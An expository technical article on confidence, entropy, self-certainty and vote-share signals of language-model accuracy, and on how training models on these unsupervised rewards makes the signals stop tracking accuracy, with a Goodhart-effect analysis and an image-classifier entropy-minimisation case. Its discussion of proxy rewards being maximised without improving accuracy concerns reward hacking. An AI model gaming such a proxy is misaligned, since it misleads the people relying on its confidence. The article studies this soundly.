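# What happens to confidence and agreement as accuracy signals when a model is trained to maximise them

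## Estimating accuracy from confidence and agreement

An accuracy signal is a quantity, computed without any correct answers, that people use to estimate how often a language model is right, or which of its answers are right. People need one when nobody has marked the model's answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, give the example of a maths tutor running on a pupil's device, which must either answer a question itself or hand it to a teacher, with no answer key. A firm about to use a model on a new kind of task also has no answer key, but wants to know what share of the answers will be right. Marking a random sample by hand would provide an estimate where someone can afford it, but labelling takes experts' time, and for the hardest questions there may be no expert.

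A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, so two runs on the same question can give different answers. The usual signals of accuracy are the probabilities themselves, the agreement between repeated answers, and the confidence the model states when asked.

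### The signals

The simplest signal is average confidence: how probable, on average, were the tokens that the model actually wrote? For an answer of $n$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a question $x$, the average log-probability is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written. Undoing the logarithm gives a typical probability per token. An answer whose three tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 comes out at 0.71. Without the division by length the figure would be the plain product, 0.36, and long answers would look doubtful merely for being long.

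Entropy uses the whole set of next-token probabilities instead of just the one belonging to the chosen token. At a single position it is

$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v),$$

summed over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the usual signal is its average over the positions in the answer. Low entropy means a confident prediction.

Self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, introduced, measures how far the probabilities are from uniform, the state in which every token is equally likely. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens it is

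$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\cdot p(j \mid x,y_{<i})\big).$$

It is zero for a uniform prediction and has no upper limit. A toy vocabulary of four tokens is enough to compare it with entropy (natural logarithms, one position):

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
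| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.70, 0.298, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.62 | 2.46 |

In the last two rows, the measures rank the two predictions in opposite order by confidence. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so very unlikely tokens contribute almost nothing. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, and it rises without limit as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero. Almost all tokens in a real vocabulary are unlikely, so the two measures are less interchangeable than their descriptions suggest.

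Vote share ignores the probabilities and looks at final answers. Sample the same question $N$ times, extract the answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, and take the fraction that match the most common one:

$$\max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a].$$

If ten attempts at a sum give 42 six times, 40 three times and 7 once, the vote share is 0.6. People call the most common answer the "majority" answer even when it has well under half the votes. The agreement score is a similar measure that starts from one particular answer and counts how many further samples match it. It can also be computed for a minority answer, so 40 would score low and 42 high. The literature uses "self-consistency" for both measures.

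Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes in its reply, as in "Answer: 42. Confidence: 0.9". *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) prompts the model for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 in the same response, and uses three additional samples to compute an agreement score for comparison.

The informal argument for vote share as a sign of accuracy is that a question usually has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so independent errors scatter while sound reasoning keeps reaching the same answer. This argument fails when the errors are not independent, for instance when most of the samples repeat a popular misconception. The argument for confidence, entropy and self-certainty is vaguer. A model's next-token predictions should be more spread out where its training was less informative, or where an early mistake has made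 the solution unusual. Stated confidence has the weakest case, since the model can write "0.9" whatever its probabilities are.

### Level and ranking

A user might want a signal to estimate how often the model is right, or to decide which answers to trust. The first use requires a good level, meaning that the signal's average is close to the true accuracy. The second requires a good ranking, meaning that correct answers get higher values than incorrect ones, whatever the average. A signal can have a good level and a poor ranking, or the reverse.

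| Answer | Correct? | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 2 | yes | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 3 | no | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 4 | no | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Signal A's average exactly equals the accuracy, but the signal is useless for identifying which answers are wrong. Signal B overstates accuracy by 45 percentage points, even though it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one.

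The standard measure of level is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort $N$ answers into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

Signal A has an ECE of 0. Signal B puts all four answers in one group, from 0.9 to 1, and has an ECE of 0.45. The grouping makes ECE stricter than a comparison of averages. For example, a signal equal to 0 on both correct answers and 1 on both incorrect ones would have an average equal to the accuracy but the worst possible ECE.

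The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher signal than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Signal A has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, and Signal B has an AUROC of 1. If Signal B's values for answers 2 and 3 were swapped, three of the four correct–incorrect pairs would still be in the right order, and the AUROC would be 0.75.

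A signal whose values are too high or too low is easier to fix than one that ranks answers badly. Someone with a few answers marked right or wrong can learn that 0.95 from Signal B means "right half the time" and convert it to 0.5, but no conversion of a constant 0.5 can separate right answers from wrong ones. Entropy and self-certainty aren't on a scale from 0 to 1, so they need a conversion like this before they can be read as estimates of accuracy.

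Whether the level matches accuracy also depends on which accuracy is meant. Single-answer accuracy, which papers often write as pass@1, is the expected fraction of correct answers when one answer is sampled per question. Majority accuracy is the fraction of questions whose most common sampled answer is correct. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on every question and scatters the rest among different wrong answers, its vote share and single-answer accuracy are both 0.6, but its majority accuracy is 1. The correct answer to a question can never have more votes than the most common answer, so the average vote share is never below single-answer accuracy measured on the same samples. The two are equal only if the correct answer is the most common, or tied for most common, on every question.

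### How well the signals work before anyone trains on them

Zollo and colleagues compared several signals on nine open reasoning models and five sets of maths and factual questions, 36 model–dataset pairs in all. Their agreement score drew one answer and checked it against 100 further samples. The averages over the 36 pairs were:

| Signal | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
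| Agreement over 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Average token probability | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Average token probability, recalibrated | 0.069 | 0.647 |

Agreement is clearly the best of the raw signals. The last row shows the same pattern as the table of invented answers, but with real models. For that row, Zollo and colleagues fitted an increasing function from token probability to the observed rate at which pairs of samples agreed. The fitted values had a better level than agreement itself, but they ranked answers as poorly as token probability did, because an increasing function keeps answers in the same order. Agreement was also much better on maths (ECE 0.037) than on factual questions (0.144), perhaps partly because samples can all repeat the same factual error.

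Entropy is moderately good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew 20 answers from the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of the 500 competition problems in the MATH500 benchmark. Mean token entropy was 0.177 on correct answers and 0.371 on incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.746. Incorrect answers also had higher entropy within 88% of the 463 problems that had both correct and incorrect answers, so easy questions having low entropy throughout can't explain all of the difference. Among wrong answers, entropy was highest on problems the model usually solved and lower on problems it nearly always failed, which makes errors hardest to detect by entropy where they are most common.

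Kang and colleagues measured self-certainty on 64 answers per question, sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a fairly hard portion of the MATH problems. Correct answers had higher self-certainty on average, but their scores overlapped a good deal with those of incorrect answers. Picking the most self-certain answer was less accurate than a plain majority vote over the same number of samples.

Stated confidence tends to be far too high on hard questions. In the measurements that Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, made before applying their own training method, Qwen3-8B got 84.4% of MATH500 right with an ECE of 0.183. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a harder mathematics competition, accuracy was 21.7% and ECE 0.753. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the model was right about once in 45 attempts and its ECE was 0.906, which puts its average stated confidence at around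 0.9. The ranking can fail too: for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AIME 2024 the AUROC was 0.365, so incorrect answers tended to carry the higher stated confidence. (With under 5% of answers correct, that last figure rests on very few successes.)

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a more careful explanation of why vote share should be close to accuracy. Pretraining rewards a model for assigning high probability to the text that comes next. If the model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on certain questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, then shifting a little probability away from it on those questions would make the model a better predictor. Pretraining should therefore produce this adjustment, provided it is easy to learn. The paper argues that it is easy when the model can predict, before writing its first token,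 how its own answers will be distributed. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is available. The rest of the mechanism is a conjecture, supported by partial proofs and more than 650 evaluations.

The evaluations largely fit the argument. When base models (those with only pretraining) answered directly, their vote shares were close to majority accuracy, and the match was about as good for small models as for large ones. When models reasoned step by step on maths, vote share no longer matched accuracy. The argument predicts this, since a model usually cannot predict the result of a calculation before doing it. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but had only a modest lead over the others, so vote share underestimated accuracy. Models trained further to follow instructions were often overconfident instead.

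No comparable argument covers entropy. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) point out that entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities, while correctness depends on the world. They prove that a fall in entropy over the answers need not raise the probability of the true one, since the model may be growing more confident in a wrong answer. Across sixteen open models and four benchmarks, the link between falling entropy and rising probability of the true answer was unreliable in base models and generally stronger after further training, though it could weaken on tasks too hard for the model. Despite the apparent conflict, this may be compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models do best. They measured the level of vote share, while Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measured whether growing certainty during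 a chain of reasoning moves toward the truth, and further training could plausibly damage the first and help the second.

### From correct answers to internal rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. When the correct answer is available, an output scores 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common procedure, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question.

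Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and the model samples eight solutions: five end in 15, two in 12 and one in 9. The two solutions ending in 12 score 1 and the other six score 0. GRPO calculates each solution's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score (0.25) from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation (0.43). This gives +1.73 for each correct solution and −0.58 for each incorrect one. An update then makes the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those of solutions with a negative advantage less probable. The updated model samples new solutions, and the process repeats. If all eight solutions score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that round.

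Two brakes keep the process steady. One limits how much a single update can change the probability of any token. The other, which some experiments leave out, is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(q,o)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)\big],$$

where $u(q,o)$ is the reward for output $o$ on question $q$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL is a measure of the difference between their probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

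An internal reward changes only the scoring rule in the training loop, replacing it with one that needs no correct answers. Zhao and colleagues replaced $u$ with self-certainty. They used 128 maths problems per update and sampled seven solutions to each, so a solution got a positive advantage if its self-certainty was above its group's average, however low that average was. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a vote in which a solution scores 1 if it ends in the group's most common answer and 0 otherwise. They sampled 64 solutions per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Other internal rewards favour low entropy or high probability of the tokens written. The survey in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "trajectory-level entropy" for a reward that is actually the average log-probability.

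Under the vote, the five solutions above that end in 15 now score 1, for an advantage of +0.77. Both correct solutions get an advantage of −1.29, so the update makes the right answer less likely.

Reward accuracy is the fraction of internal rewards that equal the reward the true answer would have given. In the example, only the solution ending in 9 gets the same score under both rules, so reward accuracy is one in eight. It is always 1 on a question whose most common answer is correct. If the most common answer is wrong and has vote share $v$, and a fraction $c$ of the samples are correct, reward accuracy is $1-v-c$, because only the samples with other wrong answers correctly get a reward of 0.

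Reward accuracy can therefore be high while majority accuracy is low. If the eight answers are instead 15 twice, the correct answer 12 once, and five different wrong answers once each, the vote still picks 15, but five of the eight rewards are now correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, they found that majority accuracy at the start of training was 37% and reward accuracy was 92%, because the model's answers were so scattered that the most common one accounted for only 16.6% of samples. They give this as a reason training can work even when the votes are poor. But on a question where the vote is wrong, every correct reward is a 0 and every 1 goes to the same wrong answer, so the update can favour a mistake even when reward accuracy is high.

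Two curves labelled "label accuracy" may also measure different things, because the term's meaning varies between papers and within one. Zuo and colleagues use it for majority accuracy. He and colleagues do the same for voting rewards, but for confidence-based rewards they use it for the accuracy of the most confident answer to each question. In one of their experiments on single problems, the test version of "label accuracy" is whether the model's answer is correct when it always picks the most probable next token.

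All these rewards are accuracy signals or closely related to them, and training raises them. For the voting reward, He and colleagues prove that the vote share tends to one under certain assumptions. Suppose training raises a model's single-answer accuracy from 40% to 60% and its average vote share from 0.50 to 0.98. The model has improved, but someone without an answer key who used vote share to estimate accuracy would now be off by 38 points, compared with 10 before training. With the vote share close to 1 on nearly every question, it may also do little to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Most papers on these methods test whether the model improved, but someone who has only the signal needs to know how much a high value still indicates about accuracy after the model has been trained to produce high values.

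## Why a maximised signal stops carrying information

A vote share of one on every question is useless as an estimate of accuracy, because a model that is usually wrong can produce it as easily as one that is usually right. For the majority-vote reward, which is either 0 or 1, a short calculation answers most of the question of how close training brings a model to that point and whether the ranking is preserved along the way.

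### What one update does to the odds

Let $p$ be the probability that a sampled solution to a question ends in the majority answer. The vote share estimates $p$ from a limited number of samples. The expected reward is $p$, and the training objective subtracts a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the reference model.

Suppose the majority answer stays the same while training finds the best model for this objective. That model has no reason to change the relative probabilities of the solutions ending in the majority answer, since they all earn the same reward and any change would add to the penalty. The same goes for the remaining solutions. This leaves only the new total probability of the majority answer, $p'$, to choose. The objective becomes

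$$p'-\beta\left[p'\log\frac{p'}{p}+(1-p')\log\frac{1-p'}{1-p}\right],$$

and its derivative is zero when

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

So the update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is correct. He and colleagues reach the same result from the general solution for objectives with this kind of penalty.

In the earlier example, five of the eight solutions end in 15 and two in the correct answer, 12. If those fractions are the true probabilities, then with $\beta=1$ the odds of 15 rise from 1.67 to 4.53, which raises its probability from 0.63 to 0.82. The probability of 12 falls from 0.25 to 0.12.

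### The convergence theorem

In practice, training takes one gradient step towards this optimum, then samples new solutions and votes again. He and colleagues' convergence theorem for this loop assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability strictly increases at every step. It concludes that this probability tends to one geometrically, with the gap shrinking by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step. In the limit, the model behaves like the starting model restricted to solutions that end in the initial majority answer.

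These assumptions are too weak for the conclusion. A probability that goes 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, with each increase half the last, keeps rising but never passes 0.6. One that goes 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on does tend to one, but more slowly than any geometric rate.

The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each step covers at least some fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}>0$ of the distance to that step's optimum. Write $\alpha$ for $e^{1/\beta}$, $\eta_k$ for the fraction covered at step $k$, and $\varepsilon_k=1-p_k$ for the probability left on other answers. Then

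$$\varepsilon_{k+1}=\varepsilon_k\left(1-\eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_k}\right).$$

To show that $\varepsilon$ shrinks fast enough, the proof needs to put the smallest possible value of the fraction into this formula. It uses the largest instead, $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$, which the fraction reaches only at $p=1$, so two of the proof's inequalities point the wrong way. The version that He and colleagues published at ICLR has the same error. The proof is easy to fix because $p_k$ never falls below its starting value $p_0$. Putting $p_0$ into the fraction gives a constant factor below one, and geometric convergence follows.

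The theorem therefore holds under the stronger assumption, but its stated rate does not hold in general. The remainder shrinks by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ per step only if every step reaches its optimum and $p$ is already close to one. With $\beta=0.1$, it would then shrink 22,000-fold per step. If each step covered a tenth of the distance to its optimum, the remainder would shrink by only about a tenth per step.

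Measurements fit the slower account. He et al. trained a model separately on each of four MATH500 problems, drawing 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer never changed. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps, and over 50 steps it went from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8%. By their figures, the remaining share shrank by an average of 7–12% per step over the last 25 steps.

That stretch is too short to show that the rate stays geometric, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyses plain gradient steps on expected reward, with no penalty, for a model that is a table of adjustable scores. It proves that the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, and no faster. GRPO's updates also weaken as the model nears full agreement, because a group of samples that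 all agree produces no update. This slowdown doesn't keep the vote share informative, because it happens only when groups rarely contain a dissenting answer, and by then the vote share in a group of that size is usually one.

The assumption of a stable majority is less safe when two answers start close together. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied questions with single-token answers, where the answer probabilities are directly available. Luck in the first few votes can put either of two close answers ahead, and the reward then widens the lead. In a simulated question with ten options and eight samples per vote, the answer that started second won 30% of the runs. The answers also affect one another because they depend on the same network parameters, so making the weaker answers less likely can make one of the leaders less likely too. Using only the starting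 model, Hwang and colleagues predicted which answer each question would settle on better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. Once an answer had passed 95%, it kept its lead on all 1,792 such questions that they continued training. The winning answer's vote share therefore still goes to 100%, but on a close question that answer may not be the one that led at the start.

For most other internal rewards, He and colleagues give only a proof sketch, which assumes that a more probable solution always earns a higher reward. They exempt self-certainty from this assumption, but it also fails for average log-probability, one of the rewards they include. A three-token solution with probability 0.9 per token has a higher average than a one-token solution with probability 0.8, yet it is less probable overall (0.73 against 0.8). The theorem covers only the vote, though a drift towards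 confident outputs is plausible for all these rewards.

### Resetting the reference model

The theorem also depends on which model the penalty refers to. In the proof, the reference at each step is the current model, so the penalty discourages a large change in any single step but not a large total change over many steps. After $k$ full steps, the odds have grown by a factor of $e^{k/\beta}$. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, also use the model from the previous step as the reference.

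*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines the penalty relative to the initial model throughout training. If the majority answer stays the same, its odds at the optimum are its initial odds multiplied once by $e^{1/\beta}$, however long training lasts. Its vote share therefore levels off below one, at a value that depends on its initial share. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly finds that when GRPO rewards correct answers and uses a fixed reference, the success rate settles at a value that depends on the reference model's success rate.

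A fixed reference should preserve the ranking. Multiplying all the odds by the same number keeps the questions in the same order by vote share as before training, so the AUROC is unchanged. But the gaps between vote shares can become too small to see. The table follows two questions whose majority answers start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | 0.5 becomes | 0.9 becomes | Chance that 64 samples all agree (first question, second question) |
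|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.96 | under 0.1%, 8% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.985 | under 0.1%, 38% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.993 | 0.9993 | 65%, 95% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.99995 | 0.999995 | 99.7%, 99.97% |

With $\beta=1$, 64 samples are usually enough to tell the two questions apart. With $\beta=0.1$, both questions almost always give a vote share of exactly one. The first produces a minority answer about once in 22,000 samples and the second about once in 198,000, so telling them apart would take tens of thousands of samples per question. If the answer is a single token, its exact probability can be read directly. But the probability of an answer reached by step-by-step reasoning is a sum over every possible solution that ends in it, and sampling is the practical way to estimate that sum.

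GRPO strengthens this effect because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1. This at least doubles the reward gap between majority solutions and the others, so the factor becomes at least $e^{2/\beta}$. In the experiments that omit the penalty, nothing keeps the vote share below one.

### An illustration with 100 questions

An invented example shows how this affects someone without an answer key. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. On 70 of them, the vote share is 0.9 and the majority answer is right 63 times. On the other 30, the vote share is 0.5 and the majority answer is right 15 times. When the majority answer is wrong, the model never produces the correct one.

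Before training, the vote share matches majority accuracy. It averages 78%, and 78 of the 100 majority answers are right. It also matches within each group, where the majority is right on 63 of the 70 questions with a 90% vote share and 15 of the 30 with a 50% share. Pairing each of the 78 questions the majority got right with each of the 22 it got wrong gives 1,716 pairs. The question with the right answer has the higher vote share in 945 of them, and 666 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.74.

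Now let training sharpen every question completely, without changing any majority answer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer accuracy | 64.2% | 78% |
| Majority accuracy | 78% | 78% |
| Average vote share | 78% | 100% |
| ECE of vote share, against majority accuracy | 0 | 0.22 |
| AUROC of vote share | 0.74 | 0.5 |

The model has improved by nearly 14 points. It now always gives the right answer on the 78 questions where the majority was right, where before it did so only some of the time. But the vote share no longer helps identify errors. Before training, a maths tutor running on this model could have handed the 30 low-share questions to a teacher, who would have caught 15 of the 22 errors. After training, the vote share is the same on all 100 questions, so the tutor could not use it to choose which ones to hand over.

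The improvement depends on the numbers chosen. If the right answer to a question has probability 0.4 and one wrong answer has probability 0.5, full sharpening reduces single-answer accuracy on that question from 40% to zero, while the vote share rises to 100%, as it does when accuracy improves.

### Errors that more samples cannot reveal

Would drawing many more samples help? Wang and colleagues split the error of a majority vote into a part that extra samples remove and a part that they do not. Their analysis covers questions with two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that one sample is correct, and draw an odd number $m$ of samples, so that there are no ties. The population majority is the answer that an unlimited number of samples would favour, which is the correct one if $\rho$ is above one half. Let $V$ be the probability that the $m$ samples favour the other answer. Then

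$$\text{probability that the vote is wrong}=\begin{cases}V & \text{if the population majority is right,}\\ 1-V & \text{if it is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

$$V\le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}.$$

Sampling variation, $V$, shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. For $\rho=0.6$, the vote is wrong about 27% of the time with nine samples and about 5% of the time with 65. For $\rho=0.4$, the vote's error rises from 73% with nine samples to 95% with 65. Averaged over many questions, the error of the vote approaches the fraction of questions whose population majority is wrong.

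The votes themselves also cannot show which case applies. A split of 39 to 26 is as likely when the leading answer is right and $\rho=0.6$ as when it is wrong and $\rho=0.4$, so no formula that uses only the counts can distinguish the two. Before training, a low vote share can still be a useful warning, but only because wrong majorities happen to be more common among low-share questions, as in the illustration. Checking that this holds for a given model and task requires knowing some of the correct answers.

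Much the same is true with more than two possible answers. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, describe voting as an amplifier of the model's most common answer. As the number of samples grows, the error rate on a question falls exponentially to zero if that answer is right, and accuracy falls exponentially to zero if it is wrong. On MATH500, wrong answers outvoted correct ones on more than a quarter of the problems for both gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

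Like drawing more samples, training on the vote removes the variation and leaves the wrong majorities in place. Unlike drawing more samples, it also removes the differences in vote share between questions. Those differences can be large at the start of training. When Wang and colleagues took 32 samples on each of 83 problems from the AMC mathematics competition, the votes ranged from badly split to nearly unanimous. In an extreme case, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2025 AIME problems, where its initial accuracy was 0.8%. Its average vote share climbed close to one, while its majority answers stayed almost all wrong and its accuracy fell to zero.

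### Which kind of Goodhart effect this is

The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to steer events. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation that destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four kinds: causal, regressional, extremal and adversarial. The odds update alone establishes one of these for the vote share, but the other three need separate evidence.

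It establishes only the causal kind, in which someone acts on the system and the action changes how the proxy relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters pupils' grades. The pupils have learned no more, and the grades no longer measure what they have learned. If the goal is majority accuracy, training on the vote is almost exactly this case. It raises the vote share on every question and, as long as the majorities are stable, leaves majority accuracy unchanged. If the goal is single-answer accuracy, the match is looser because training changes that too, raising it where the majority is right and lowering it where the majority is wrong.

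Regressional effects come from selection. If a proxy equals the goal plus noise, choosing the cases with the highest proxy also chooses cases with a lot of noise, so the goal falls short of the proxy. The effect is usually mild, since a higher proxy still means a higher goal on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that it stays mild when the noise is normally distributed. When extreme values of the noise are common enough compared with those of the goal, the relationship reverses among the highest scores. Choosing the most confident of many answers carries this risk. The odds update differs because it changes the signal on every question instead of selecting questions where the signal is high. In training on the vote, the closest thing to a regressional effect occurs on the near-tied questions that Hwang and colleagues describe, where a lucky early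 vote becomes permanent.

An extremal effect occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy to values outside the range in which anyone had observed its relationship to the goal. The odds update alone does not predict this, because it treats each question separately and leaves the mix of solutions behind each answer unchanged. Single-answer accuracy should therefore move towards the initial majority accuracy and stop there, so a fall well below that must have another cause. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model answering "0" to every maths problem would satisfy a majority-vote reward perfectly. Updates to shared parameters could produce such a model even if "0" was never initially the majority answer. In one test by He and colleagues, 1,024 updates on rewards fixed by the initial votes raised the majority-vote reward to its maximum and reduced accuracy on three other sets of competition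 problems to zero. The odds update explains the rise in reward, but it can't explain why accuracy fell to zero. Only training runs can show how often such collapses happen and how soon.

Adversarial effects require another party with its own goals, who responds to the proxy. In the standard story, the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use, and that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applied the four kinds to reward models, which are networks trained to score another model's outputs. It did not expect adversarial effects in its own data because the models were too weak for such strategies, and it warned that its results might break down for stronger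 ones. Today's models are far stronger, so weakness no longer rules out adversarial effects. But the odds update does not require the model to act strategically, and a vote share of one is not evidence that it did.

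## Entropy minimisation in image classifiers

Researchers saw confidence stop tracking accuracy in image classifiers several years before they trained language models on votes. Classifiers are also the simpler case, because a classifier assigns a probability to every class on a fixed list in one pass. Researchers can therefore compute its entropy and its confidence (here, the probability of its top class) without sampling.

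A classifier trained on clean photographs makes far more mistakes on noisy, blurred or snow-covered ones. Test-time adaptation tries to reduce these errors by adjusting the model on the new images, without labels. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) did this by minimising entropy alone, where earlier work had used entropy as an extra term alongside other training losses. Entropy minimisation has since become the dominant choice for a wide range of test-time methods, according to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026).

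### What Tent changes

Tent adjusts only the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer takes each channel (one of the features the network computes from an image), subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$:

$$x'=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

For each batch of test images, Tent replaces the values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from training with values computed from the batch. It then averages the entropy of the model's class predictions for the images and moves every $\gamma$ and $\beta$ one gradient step to lower that average. The new $\gamma$ and $\beta$ take effect from the next batch. These scales and shifts make up under 1% of the parameters, and the rest stay fixed. When Wang and colleagues updated all the parameters, the result was never better than the unadapted model.

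They tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, two sets of small images with artificial corruptions. At the highest severity, the error rates were:

| | No adaptation | New $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |

Most of the gain came from recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which does not involve entropy. The entropy step reduced the error by a further three to five points. On ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to larger photographs from 1,000 classes, it reduced the error by about six points. But Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers.

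### Why accuracy can rise without labels

Wang and colleagues chose entropy partly because low-entropy predictions were more often right. But sharpening each prediction separately could not make any of them more accurate. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers the entropy $H$ changes the score of class $k$ in proportion to

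$$p_k\,(\log p_k+H).$$

With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 and the scores change by +0.23, −0.09 and −0.14, which gives new probabilities of 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08. *CAMA* (2026) proves that such a step widens the top class's lead over every other class. If the model could adjust each image's scores separately, every image would keep its original label while the model's confidence in that label rose towards one, much as the odds update makes a majority answer more probable without changing it.

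Accuracy changes because all the images pass through the same scales and shifts. An adjustment that makes the model more confident on some images also changes the scores of others, and some of those end up with a different predicted class.

The improvement in accuracy can't come mainly from the images that the model already classifies correctly. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, tested this on images with moderate noise. They removed every initially correct image, 45% of the set, from the data that Tent adapted on. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 points, against 12.4 with nothing removed. When they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, the gain was still 7.9 points. It is less clear how much the uncertain images help. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation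 without Forgetting*, found with the same kind of noise that low-entropy images contributed more, and that including very uncertain ones could hurt.

Wang and colleagues adapted on batches because the entropy of a single prediction can be minimised trivially by putting all the probability on the top class. But even with shared parameters, a model can reach zero entropy by confidently giving every image the same class. *CAMA* proves that if every image in a batch already has the same top class, driving the entropy to zero drives that class's average probability to one.

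### From improvement to collapse

Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, tracked this failure while running Tent with ViT-Base, a widely used image model, on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. On images with artificial snow, the model's uncertainty dropped quickly. Accuracy improved briefly and then fell, and the model ended up giving extremely high probability to one class. Its accuracy was 10.5%, compared with 24.5% without adaptation. (The paper plots confidence but doesn't tabulate it.) Filtering out the most uncertain images before each update did not prevent the collapse.

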